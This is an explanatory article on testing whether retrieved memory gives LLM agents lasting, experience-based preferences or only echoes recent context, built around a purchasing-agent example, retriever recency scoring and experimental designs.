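# Testing whether retrieved memory gives LLM agents lasting preferences or only repeats recent context

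## How prompt memory works and what would count as a lasting preference

An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task. The model reads a prompt describing the situation and outputs an action, such as a search query, a line of code or a message. The program executes the action and adds the result to the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change while the agent works, so one task doesn't alter the model that handles the next. To carry information across tasks, many developers give the agent a memory store, a collection of text outside the model, and have the program copy selected entries into each new prompt. This copied text is prompt memory.

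An agent with a memory store can seem to have formed its own tastes or strategies. For example, a purchasing agent may keep returning to one supplier, or a story-writing agent may set story after story at sea. The agent may have acquired a preference from experience, but the pattern could equally come from text the model has just read or from a leaning the model had before the agent ran. Telling these explanations apart requires understanding how the memory works and defining "preference" in a way that an agent could fail to meet.

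### One cycle of memory

Suppose a purchasing agent can order workshop parts from two suppliers, Alder and Birch. Each complete order, from request to delivery, is an episode. In the first episode, the agent buys bearings from Alder, and they arrive on time. The program then clears the prompt but keeps the raw trajectory, an unedited record of what the agent observed, what it did and what resulted. The memory writer, usually another LLM call, selects what to save from this record and how to word it. It may save the trajectory unchanged or a distilled lesson such as "Alder delivers on time; use it for urgent orders". A week later, someone asks the agent for gaskets. The retriever scores the stored entries against the new request and picks the best few, which the program adds to the prompt alongside the request. The model reads both and orders from Alder again, and the memory writer then adds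 another entry about Alder.

Three expressions describe the cycle:

M = W(H)

r = R(M, q)

y ~ π(· | q, r)

The memory writer W turns the history of past episodes, H, into the memory store M. Given a new task q, the retriever R selects entries r from M. π is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The dot stands for the answer, the vertical bar means "given", and the wavy line means that the program draws the answer y at random according to those probabilities.

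Beyond the terms in the short form, *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of agent memory, conditions the action on a fixed system instruction, I, and writes the model's weights as θ. For testing, the recent context, c, also matters. This is text from the current or last few episodes that is still in the prompt only because the program has not cleared it. The fuller form is y ~ π_θ(· | I, c, q, r). With the weights and the instruction fixed, past episodes can affect the answer only through c and r. If c is cleared, two copies of an agent that receive the same task and the same retrieved entries have identical probabilities for every answer, no matter how much the rest of their histories differ.

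Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, expresses the next state of the memory store as a function of its current state, the input, the action, the feedback and any reward. The agent's choices therefore determine what the memory writer can record, and the records shape later choices. An agent that happens to try Alder first may never record anything about Birch. Du warns that one bad entry can contaminate many later steps.

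The design goes back to two systems from 2023. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated a town of twenty-five characters, each with a "memory stream" of observations. The program retrieved entries from this stream by recency, importance and relevance, and the model periodically drew general conclusions from it, called reflections. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short critique of each failed attempt and read it before trying again, usually keeping at most three critiques at a time.

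In the simulated town, a different memory writer turned the same kind of history into a different apparent preference. Park and colleagues asked a character called Klaus to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with. When the memory store held only raw observations, the model named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus met often but only in passing. When it also held reflections, the model named Maria, who shares Klaus's interest in research. The choice of Wolfgang seems to reflect little more than how often his name turned up. The choice of Maria rests on an inference about what Klaus cares about, but the model drew that inference using whatever ideas about friendship it had learned in training.

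### Two views of a genuine preference

Whether prompt memory can give an agent a genuine preference depends partly on what counts as the agent. On the weights-only view, the agent is just the model, so a new preference would require a change to its weights. The whole-system view also counts the memory store, memory writer and retriever as parts of the agent, so a disposition can reside in the store.

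*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for the weights-only view. It discusses learning rather than preference, but the argument applies fairly well to both. An agent that only adds to a store runs the same model in its thousandth session as in its first (θ_t = θ_0). The paper compares this to writing a lesson in a diary, which helps only if a new situation is similar enough to the old one to prompt the writer to open the diary, whereas a person who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. On this account, stored text is a memo, and the agent loses whatever it gained from the text when someone withholds it.

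Xu and colleagues also try to show that the difference has consequences for performance. Suppose a domain has k basic concepts, and each task requires combining two of them, which makes N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs. An agent with n worked pairs in its store gets those right. On the remaining pairs it must generalise from retrieved examples, and Xu and colleagues assume that its accuracy there cannot exceed some ceiling a. Overall accuracy is then at most n/N + (1 − n/N)a, and reaching a target t above a requires

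n ≥ N(t − a)/(1 − a).

Twenty concepts form 190 pairs. If the ceiling is 60% and the target is 90%, the store must contain at least 143 of those pairs. A learner that updates its weights may need far fewer, because the number it needs depends on how complex the combining rule is, not on the number of pairs.

The bound depends on a. If the model can work out the rule from a few retrieved examples, a reaches the target and the bound falls to zero, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They report no matched experiment on a leading model, and the comparisons they cite have mixed results. Yao and colleagues found that agents with reflections trained into their weights beat agents that kept them in a store, and that the gap grew on unfamiliar types of question. Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning and examples in the prompt generalised about equally well. The theorem also concerns tasks with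 right answers, which many preferences lack. It is best read as a reason to measure how far stored experience carries over, rather than as proof that it cannot.

The whole-system view comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. Otto wants to see an exhibition, so he looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address, because the entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. They also describe Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. Twin Otto walks to 51st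 Street, and the difference between his belief and Otto's lies in their notebooks.

Two agents with the same weights but different stores differ in the same way as Otto and his twin. If one orders from Alder and the other from Birch, the store accounts for the difference. Clark and Chalmers set conditions on which notebooks count. Otto consults his whenever it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and accepts it automatically. The information is also there because he endorsed it earlier, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary. Most of these conditions carry over to agents. The retriever has to return the entry when it is relevant, and the model has to act on it. An entry that an experimenter planted would fail the condition about past endorsement.

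Their argument is mainly about belief. It mentions desire only in an aside about a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. Wikforss, in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, notes that extending beliefs and desires beyond the skull is a more radical claim than extending the processing that serves them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make the more radical claim about agents of the Generative Agents type. On a dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. They argue that a sentence in the memory stream that states a desire can give an agent such a disposition, and their example is the character who spent two simulated days organising a Valentine's Day party. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) also argues that a stored sentence counts as a desire because of the role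 the architecture gives it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some theories tie desire to conscious pleasure, and on those theories an agent without consciousness would have no desires.

The party is a poor example of an acquired preference, however, because Park and colleagues wrote the intention to hold it into the character's starting description. The character may have had a desire in the dispositional sense, but experience in the town did not produce it.

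Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, objects to the notebook argument. Beliefs normally change together. Someone who learns that the museum has been demolished stops believing that it is on 53rd Street and that its café makes a good latte. Changing one notebook entry doesn't automatically change the others, so Otto could record the demolition on page 20 and still have the museum's address on page 10. Weiskopf concludes that such entries lack a central feature of belief, but he allows that a notebook could qualify if its owner reliably revised it, because his account requires updating but no particular mechanism for it.

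An LLM agent's memory writer can check for contradictions each time it saves something, and Du describes a well-designed one as doing so. A model that finds both entries in its prompt may also reconcile them on the spot. Whether a given agent does either is an empirical question. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) gave agents long sequences of facts in which later statements contradicted earlier ones, told them to trust the later ones, and asked questions that depended on the revision. Their benchmark tested this ability and three others, and none of the kinds of memory system they tried mastered all four. Weiskopf's complaint therefore applies to some actual agents, and the extent to which it applies can be measured.

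Experiments can settle that part of the dispute. They can also settle how far stored experience carries over to new cases, on which Xu and colleagues base their claim about performance. They cannot settle whether the store counts as part of the agent. Removing the store would not decide this, because both sides expect behaviour to revert to that of the bare model. Xu and colleagues would take that result as confirmation that the model learned nothing, whereas Clark and Chalmers compare removing an external component to removing part of a brain.

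### Five marks of a lasting preference

A definition for experimental use should therefore not presuppose either view. Call a tendency a lasting preference if the agent acquired it from experience and it has these five marks:

1. Persistence. The tendency is still there in a new episode, after the program has cleared the recent context.
2. Causal dependence. It depends on the stored experience: change what the store records about past episodes, hold the model, the instruction and the task fixed, and the tendency changes too.
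3. Carry-over. It appears in situations that differ from the stored ones in wording, in surface detail and in the options on offer.
4. Responsiveness. When the favoured option starts to turn out badly, the tendency weakens or reverses as new episodes enter the store.
5. Selectivity. It affects choices to which it is relevant and leaves unrelated output as varied as before.

For the purchasing agent, this means that it still favours Alder with a clean prompt, but stops doing so if someone replaces the entries with records of late deliveries. It would also favour a new supplier that is as punctual as Alder, switch to Birch after a run of late deliveries from Alder, and write its emails the same way as an agent without the memory. An agent might do well on three of these marks and badly on two. Each mark is a matter of degree, and any threshold is a convention that an experimenter should fix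 in advance.

Some of these requirements conflict. A tendency that changed after every disappointing delivery would be responsive but hardly lasting. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea of dispositions that are durable but open to revision, which is about the right balance. Carry-over and selectivity need a similar compromise, because a preference should extend to new cases but not to every case. In the paper's example, a taste for gardening is relevant to a request for a weekend activity but not to a request for a train ticket.

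Selectivity is the most debatable of the five, because people's tastes affect how they respond to unrelated things and are still considered real. It is still useful in practice because retrieved text can make all of a model's output resemble that text, and the agent will then seem to prefer whatever its entries contain.

### What else could produce the same behaviour

Each term in the fuller formula suggests a rival explanation. The recent context c may include the previous order, so the model continues a pattern it can see. The weights θ may give the model a built-in tendency that it shows even without memory. The instruction I may contain a persona ("you are a cautious buyer who values reliability") or a direct command. The model may also copy the wording of the retrieved entries r, or the actions they record, without using the results they report. Output that stays close to retrieved entries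 even when the task requires something new is known as memory anchoring.

The table sets out what one should expect if each explanation were the whole story.

| Explanation | Persistence | Causal dependence | Carry-over | Responsiveness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent context | No; it fades once the program clears the prompt | No; editing the store makes no difference | Possible within a session | Only while the outcomes are still in the prompt | No firm prediction |
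| Imitation of retrieved text | Yes, while the retriever returns the entries | Yes | Weak; it falls off as the new task looks less like the entries | No; the model copies a recorded action even if the result was bad | No; unrelated output also drifts towards any entries in the prompt |
| Built-in tendency | Yes | No; it is the same with an empty store | Yes | No response to stored outcomes | Yes, trivially; the store adds nothing |
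| Persona or instruction | Yes, because every prompt contains it | No, unless someone wrote the persona into the store | Yes, often broadly | Weak, unless the instruction calls for it | Depends on the wording; a persona may colour everything |
| Lasting preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Persistence alone rules out only recent context. An agent whose behaviour had any of the other three explanations would still pass. Causal dependence rules out built-in tendencies and ordinary personas, and it is fairly easy to demonstrate. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) carried out memory transplants, giving one agent the accumulated memory of another, and the recipients came to behave more like the donors. But imitation predicts the same result. The main evidence separating a preference from copying therefore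 has to come from carry-over and responsiveness, which are harder to test.

The table's rows can also overlap in practice, because a persona can be stored as if it were experience. Park and colleagues loaded each character's starting description into its memory phrase by phrase, so a statement that the pharmacist John Lin loves to help people was stored alongside the things he later observed. *MemoryForge* (2026) goes much further and generates an entire autobiographical memory from a short description of a fictional person. Editing such a memory would change the agent's behavior, even though none of the agent's tendencies came from anything that happened to it. Causal dependence therefore has to mean dependence on stored experience, and an experimenter needs to know where each entry came from.

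Built-in tendencies can also get into the store, because the memory writer is usually an LLM with leanings of its own and may draw the same lesson from different episodes. If agents with opposite histories all store a lesson favouring caution, the lesson probably reflects the writer more than the history. Running the same memory writer on histories with contrasting outcomes would reveal this. Comparing the agent with and without its store would miss it, since the store does change the agent's behaviour.

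*Memory as Asset* (2026) makes a common argument for memory, that agents without persistent memory cannot develop consistent preferences. This is reasonable as a claim about acquiring preferences after deployment. But an agent without memory can still behave consistently, because a built-in tendency can be stable. A memory study that never runs the agent with an empty store may report a built-in tendency as an acquired preference.

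Distilled lessons are harder to classify. Suppose the memory writer has saved "always use Alder" and the model obeys. This resembles following an instruction, except that the instruction came from the agent's own experience. On the whole-system view, an acquired preference in such an agent may simply take this form. The behaviour has the marks of a preference if late deliveries lead the memory writer to revise the lesson, and if the agent applies the reason behind it to suppliers that the lesson does not name. If the lesson stays in the store unchanged and the model goes on obeying it, the agent is following a standing instruction that it wrote itself.

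### The agent's preferences and the user's

Much of the research on memory and preference concerns users' preferences. An assistant that books aisle seats because its memory records that the user likes them is acting on the user's preference, not its own. Du gives the example of an assistant that condenses three corrections of a date format into the entry "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes episodic experience, which covers an agent's earlier decisions, failures and outcomes, from personalized memory, which covers the habits and constraints of particular users. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes ShareMem, a system that uses a similar division. It pools transferable experience across many users but recalls personal constraints only from the current user's memory. Such an agent can act on lessons from episodes in which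 it took no part, which makes it even harder to call a resulting preference its own.

An experimenter can test whether a tendency comes from the user's wishes or from the agent's own record of what worked by telling the agent that it now works for somebody else, without changing the memory store. A tendency that served the old user's wishes should disappear, while one based on the agent's own record should remain. Entries that mix the two, such as "the user was pleased when I chose Alder", will give less clear results.

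Studies of user preferences are still relevant to an agent's own preferences because both rely on the same process. A memory writer has to infer a general tendency from particular episodes, a retriever has to find it at the right moment, and a model with fixed weights has to apply it where it belongs. Both can also fail in the same ways. Lu and colleagues observe that agents with ordinary memory act on outdated preferences, which is a failure of responsiveness, or treat an instruction for one occasion as a standing wish, which is a failure of selectivity. They train a memory writer to attach to each claim the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. A request for oat milk in one delivery then stays in memory without affecting later orders. On two benchmarks of personalised assistance, this method did better than the other memory systems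 they compared.

In studies of user preferences, the benchmark's designers know what the simulated user wants, so they can tell when the agent gets it wrong. There is no known correct answer for what an agent itself prefers. The closest substitute is to control which options were rewarded in the stored episodes, then check whether the agent's choices follow the rewards or only the text.

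## Separating recent context from stored memory

Suppose the purchasing agent has placed three orders with Alder and now places a fourth. The program may never have cleared the first three from the prompt, so the agent could be repeating them without using the memory store. Or the program may have cleared them and the retriever put them back, because many retrievers rank new or recently used entries above old ones. Clearing the prompt removes leftover text but doesn't stop the retriever from returning recent entries, so an agent can pass a simple persistence test using only entries from the day before.

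### How a retriever favours recent entries

For their simulated town, Park and colleagues scored each stored entry as

score = recency + importance + relevance.

The program ranks stored entries by a weighted sum of relevance, importance and recency, with all three weights set to 1. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the current situation. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program saves the entry. For example, tidying a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry. Before adding the terms, the program rescales each one so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It then fills the prompt with entries, starting with the highest-ranked.

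At that rate of decay, recency is about 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after thirty days. Rescaling can make the effect of age much stronger. If every entry is less than a day old, raw recency only ranges from 0.89 to 1, but the rescaled term still ranges from 0 to 1. A few hours' difference in age then counts as much as the gap between the most and least relevant entries.

Because h is measured from the last retrieval, retrieving an entry makes the program more likely to retrieve it again. Suppose two entries are both a week old and equally relevant and important, one praising Alder and one praising Birch. If the program happened to retrieve only the Alder entry yesterday, that entry's raw recency is 0.89 and the Birch entry's is 0.43. The program therefore picks the Alder entry next time, which resets its h to zero, while the Birch entry's recency keeps falling. The agent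 then looks increasingly loyal to Alder although nothing new has happened with either supplier.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scoring scheme. LangChain's *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever*, a guide to a popular toolkit for building LLM applications, describes a retriever that also counts hours since last access, so that frequently used entries stay "fresh". Mem0, a company that sells a memory layer for agents, introduced an optional version in June 2026. It multiplies an entry's relevance by up to 1.5 if the agent used the entry recently and by as little as 0.3 if it did not. This can put a weak recent match above a strong old one, although Mem0 maintains that strong matches still rank higher when they are old. If both entries pass the initial filter, a recently used one with a relevance of 0.2 can score 0.30,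 while an idle one with a relevance of 0.9 can score as little as 0.27.

Other designs avoid some of this. *EvolveMem* (2026) bases recency on an entry's age and has a setting that turns it off. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight on recency to zero in all its experiments. It still raises an entry's importance each time the entry seems to have helped with an answer. This could also let a few entries crowd out the rest, so *MEMOIR* adds a bonus for entries that the retriever has rarely returned.

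The step that writes memories can itself favor recent events. Park and colleagues had the model choose what to reflect on by reading the hundred most recent records. The topic of a lesson distilled this way may come from the last day or two, even if the lesson appears to summarize a long history.

### Clearing, delaying and plotting influence by age

The first step is to clear the prompt between episodes, so that the recent context c is empty. This means clearing the conversation and anything else that carries information from the last episode into the next, such as running summaries, scratch files that the agent reads on startup, or a "recently ordered" panel on a supplier's web page. The only reliable way to check that c is empty is to save the exact prompt and read it.

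The experimenter then adds a delay filled with unrelated episodes. The purchasing agent might translate memos or tidy spreadsheets, but not order stationery, which could create new entries about suppliers. The length of the delay depends on whether the retriever measures recency in hours or episodes. If it uses hours, fifty filler episodes run in ten minutes will barely change the recency term, so the experimenter must also advance the clock. The filler can also spoil the test by causing the retriever to return an Alder entry, which resets that entry's last-access time. Freezing the store, including its access times, prevents this during the final test.

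The experimenter should then log every retrieved entry, with the date it was written, the date it was last retrieved, its place in the prompt, and the episodes it was based on. An analysis that used only the date an entry was written could count old evidence as recent. A reflection written this morning may rest on observations from last month, and when the system in *MEMOIR* merges several entries, the merged entry takes the date of the newest one.

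The last step is to plot influence on choice against age. One workable measure for entries of age a is

I(a) = P(Alder | q, r) − P(Alder | q, r₋ₐ),

where r₋ₐ is the retrieved set r with neutral text of equal length in place of the entries of age a. The experimenter estimates both probabilities by running the task many times. Anand and colleagues use a similar leave-one-out comparison to judge which entries supported an answer. It is better to remove a whole age group than one entry at a time, because with five entries praising Alder, taking out any one of them may change nothing even though the five together settle the choice.

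This measure covers only entries that reached the prompt, so it needs a second curve showing how often the retriever returns entries of each age. Suppose the retriever returns a day-old entry 80% of the time and a month-old entry 10% of the time, and either entry raises the chance of choosing Alder by ten percentage points once it is in the prompt. The average effect is then eight points for the newer entry and one point for the older one, and the difference comes entirely from the retriever. If instead the retrieval curve is flat and the influence curve falls with age, the model is giving less weight to older entries, because of either their dates or their positions in the prompt.

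The effects of a memory entry's date and its position in the prompt also need to be separated. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models told to go by the newer of two conflicting sources generally did so more reliably when that source also came last in the prompt. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models were less likely to change an answer when the confirming evidence came first. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a small classifier was trained to read an opponent's past moves from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, and the first and last moves were the easiest to recover and the middle ones the hardest. Shuffling the entries from run to run averages out the effect of position, and running some trials without dates shows how much the dates contribute.

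### The conflict test

Plotting by the age of the evidence works best when old and new evidence disagree. In a conflict test, many old episodes favour option A, the last few favour option B, and the experimenter checks which the agent picks.

Suppose the purchasing agent's store holds forty records from a month ago in which Alder delivered faster than Birch, and three from yesterday in which Birch was faster. The retriever returns five entries, and all forty-three are equally relevant and important. Under the scoring rule from the simulated town, yesterday's three records get a rescaled recency of 1 and the rest get 0. The prompt therefore contains three records for Birch and two for Alder, although the store favours Alder by forty to three. If the experimenter sets the weight on recency to zero and breaks ties at random, that change alone almost always reverses the majority. The five entries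 will include no Birch record about 68% of the time, and a Birch majority less than once in a thousand draws.

| If the choice comes from... | Prompt not cleared | Cleared, retriever favours recent entries | Cleared, recency weight zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent context alone | Birch | Neither | Neither |
| The majority of retrieved entries | Birch | Birch | Alder |
| A preference based on the whole record | Alder, unless the new records point to a real change | Same | Same |
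| A built-in tendency towards Alder | Alder | Alder | Alder |

To tell the bottom two rows apart, the experimenter can swap the suppliers' names throughout the store. A preference based on the record then moves to Birch, while a built-in tendency stays with Alder. Raw trajectories alone cannot support a preference based on the whole record, because a model that reads two Alder records cannot know that there are thirty-eight more. The store would also need a summary of the record, such as a tally or a distilled lesson.

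Choosing Birch can be reasonable. If Alder has closed its local depot, only yesterday's three records matter, and an agent that stuck with Alder would fail on responsiveness. Even without such news, a sensible buyer might discount old evidence. If each record's weight is multiplied by 0.995 every hour, the forty old records have a combined weight of about 1.1 and the three new ones about 2.7, so the buyer would choose Birch. If the old records were only a week old, they would weigh about 17 and the buyer would choose Alder. The right discount depends on how quickly suppliers change, which the experimenter controls and the agent has to work out.

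It helps to run two versions of the test. In one, something has changed, and the recent records mention it. In the other, nothing has changed, and Birch's recent wins are luck. Luck is plausible only if the old records are mixed. If Alder was faster in only twenty-four of the forty, Birch would win any given three deliveries in a row about 6% of the time. An agent that weighs its evidence should switch to Birch in the first version and mostly stay with Alder in the second, whereas an agent that follows the latest records will switch in both. Varying the number of recent records from one to twenty shows how much new evidence it takes to outweigh the old.

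Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, ran a small test of this kind. Their agents played a naming game, in which partners try to pick the same made-up label and each agent sees a few records of earlier rounds. In controlled prompts, one record disagreed with the other two or four, and the researchers moved it from the oldest position to the newest. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 often followed the last record, while the 32-billion version usually kept to the majority. This difference may help explain the results of the full game, in which agents saw ten records and partners were drawn at random. Every group of ten 14B agents reached agreement at some point, but only one group in nine still agreed at the end, compared with all nine groups of 32B agents. Because the two models belong to the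 same family and saw the same kind of history, experimenters cannot assume that recency has a fixed effect across LLMs and correct for it.

### Following the last outcome and sticking with the first

The clearest case of choice driven by recent context comes from Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. They had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024, choose between two options a hundred times, and showed them what both options had paid after each choice. They ran forty agents on each of four such tasks for every combination of model and history format. They then compared the choices with those of a "recency player", which always picks whichever option did better in the previous round. Averaged over the tasks, the models matched this player in 78 to 91% of decisions, depending on the model and the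 format. People matched it in 67%.

Some of that agreement is weak evidence that the models follow recent outcomes. In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while B gave 1 point nine times in ten and lost 10 points otherwise. The recency player picks B about 90% of the time in this task, so an agent that always chose B would match it in about 90% of decisions without looking at the history. A different task gives better evidence. On each round, with equal odds, either B gave 9 points and A gave none, or A gave 6 and B gave none. An agent that always chose the same option would match the recency player half the time, but the models matched it 87 to 100% of the time. After the rare 10-point loss, the models mostly abandoned B on the next trial and had largely returned to it by the one after, which also supports the recency account.

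The pattern persisted when Horowitz and Plonsky put the complete list of past results into every prompt, so missing information doesn't explain it. But it wasn't universal. In the chat format, GPT-4o mini fitted the recency player less well (78%) than it fitted a rule of staying after a gain and switching otherwise (88%). When Gemini had the full list, 96% of its choices in the task where B never paid less than A matched those of a player who goes by long-run averages.

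Newer models sometimes do the opposite and stick with an early choice. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek chose between two options that were rewarded equally often. The models almost always began with the first option, X, and early rewards then kept them choosing it. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 chose X 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so most runs must have stayed largely with one option or the other. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two peers over fifty rounds. They settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even though it was the worse one in many runs.

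Feedback may partly explain the difference. The agents that followed the last outcome could see the reward the other option would have given, whereas an agent in a standard bandit task sees only the reward for the option it chooses. Either way, early commitment complicates the conflict test. An agent that commits to an option after its first few results will choose the one that the old episodes favour, just as an agent with a lasting preference would. Clearing and shuffling will break this commitment if it depends on text at the top of the prompt. A fitted repetition bias can help show whether any remaining tendency to choose that option is only a habit of repeating the previous choice.

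### More visible history can change the apparent character

Recent context can include much more text than the last result. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models in four social dilemmas, games where each player is tempted to act selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. In 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game, cooperation fell when the models could see more past rounds.

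The eighteen declines varied widely in size. In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 93% of the time when it could see two rounds and 7% when it could see eighty, while Mistral-7B's cooperation fell only from 38% to 35%. Cooperation was also usually very low when models could see no history, and it rose once they could see one or two rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round at every history length above zero, so a model that cooperates in one game may not do so in another.

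In a further experiment, one player saw two rounds of history and its partner saw eighty. Llama 4 Scout cooperated 32% of the time with the short history and 4% with the long one, although both players had the same weights and were in the same game. The history was text in the prompt, not retrieved memory, so the experiment does not show whether any of this difference would have lasted after the prompt was cleared.

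A longer history also lengthens the prompt, and long prompts can degrade a model's performance whatever they contain. To separate the effects of history and prompt length, Liu and colleagues always showed the model eighty rounds of the Trust Game, but replaced all but the latest X rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Model | All 80 rounds real | Latest 40 real | Latest 10 real | Latest 2 real |
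|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 32 | 66 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 12 | 71 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 11 | 46 | 84 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 29 | 33 | 45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 13 | 26 | 36 |

The number of rounds shown never changed, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The content of the records mattered a great deal, at least for the top three models.

The design is also an imperfect test of conflict between old, invented records of cooperation and recent, real rounds, because the real rounds came from the game in progress. Once the invented records had led the players to cooperate, the latest two rounds were probably cooperative too, which removed the conflict. The column with forty real rounds is more informative about recency. Half the visible history showed perfect cooperation, yet Gemma and Scout cooperated hardly more than they had without those records. Either the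 later half influenced them more, or betrayal influenced them more than cooperation did. Putting the real rounds first and the invented ones last would show which.

Written reasoning reduced cooperation in many settings. With eighty rounds visible in the Trust Game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time when it had to reason before acting and 100% when it only had to name its move. An experimenter comparing agents with different memories should therefore hold the reasoning instructions fixed, since changing them can shift behavior more than changing the history.

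### When the supporting evidence gets older

A tendency can disappear after a delay simply because the retriever no longer finds the entries behind it. In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared twelve memory systems and two simpler baselines, partly on how well they handled older evidence. One of their benchmarks, LoCoMo, asks questions about long conversations of up to 32 sessions. They grouped the questions by the number of sessions between the earliest piece of evidence needed and the end of the conversation, and scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

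The score for plain retrieval by semantic similarity fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the gap widened. Systems that link entries in a graph or arrange them in levels, such as Cognee, MemOS and MemoryOS, stayed substantially higher. Plain similarity search has no recency term, so a drop with age does not by itself show that a retriever favours new entries. Old evidence may rank lower because more entries saved since then also match the query. The questions may also be harder at wider gaps, because the gap is measured from the earliest piece of evidence and tends to be wide when an answer needs evidence from several sessions.

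When a later entry has replaced an older one, an agent needs to retrieve the later one too. On questions about facts that had changed, Zhou and colleagues found the correct current answer in 44% of responses from Zep, which stores facts in a graph with dates, and in 20% of those from plain similarity search. A purchasing agent that finds last year's praise of Alder, for example, also needs to find the note that Alder has since closed its depot.

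Making entries fade with time can also make retrieval worse. When Anand and colleagues let an entry's importance decay or fall after disuse, the share of the needed evidence that appeared in the top five results dropped by 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points on questions that combined several facts. The agent could still need an entry that had been idle for ten sessions.

These benchmarks test whether an agent can answer questions about the past, not whether the past still affects its choices, so they are only a rough guide to how long a preference might last. They do suggest a useful check. Whenever a preference disappears after a delay, the experimenter can add the old entries to the prompt by hand and repeat the choice. If the agent favours Alder again, the evidence was still stored and effective, but the retriever had stopped finding it. If the agent remains indifferent, the earlier preference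 probably depended on something that the delay removed, such as leftover context or a recent entry that should appear in the log.

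## Choosing the conditions to compare and counting independent runs

If an agent still favours Alder after the program clears the prompt, the tendency must come from something other than recent context. Recent context may still have contributed before then, perhaps more than the other source. To find out how much each source adds, an experimenter has to switch recent context and retrieved memory on and off separately and compare all four combinations.

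### The two-by-two design

Suppose the purchasing agent has worked through several weeks of episodes in which Alder was the more punctual supplier. The experimenter now gives it an order that either supplier could fill, and repeats the request many times. Depending on the trial, the prompt contains the transcripts of the last three episodes, entries from the retriever, both, or neither. The retriever must skip entries from the last three episodes, because otherwise the same deliveries would count as both recent context and retrieved memory.

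The table gives the percentage of orders that go to Alder for four possible agents. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Neither | Recent context only | Retrieved memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows recent context | 50 | 78 | 55 | 80 |
| Follows the store | 50 | 55 | 76 | 79 |
| Follows either source | 50 | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Needs both sources | 50 | 52 | 51 | 80 |

For the agent that follows recent context, adding recent context raises the rate by 28 points without retrieved memory and by 25 points with it, an average of 26.5. Adding retrieved memory raises the rate by 5 points without recent context and by 2 points with it, an average of 3.5. For the agent that follows the store, the averages are 4 points for recent context and 25 for retrieved memory.

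Averages are less helpful for the other two agents. A common shortcut is to remove the store from the complete agent and see what changes. With the agent that follows either source, this lowers the rate only from 80 to 78%, so the store looks useless, although it adds 26 points on its own. With the agent that needs both, removing the store lowers the rate from 80 to 52%, so the store seems to account for the whole effect. An agent could need both sources if the entries recommend "the supplier we used last time" and only the recent transcripts show which one that was.

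*MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps, tested three of the four combinations of short-term and long-term memory. An agent called Agent-S2 completed 45% of tasks within three attempts with both kinds of memory, and 25% without long-term memory. The researchers also tested removing both kinds. They had a practical reason not to test long-term memory alone, since agents without short-term memory were essentially unusable. In a test of preference, the "no recent context" condition should therefore remove text from earlier episodes but keep the agent's record of its current task.

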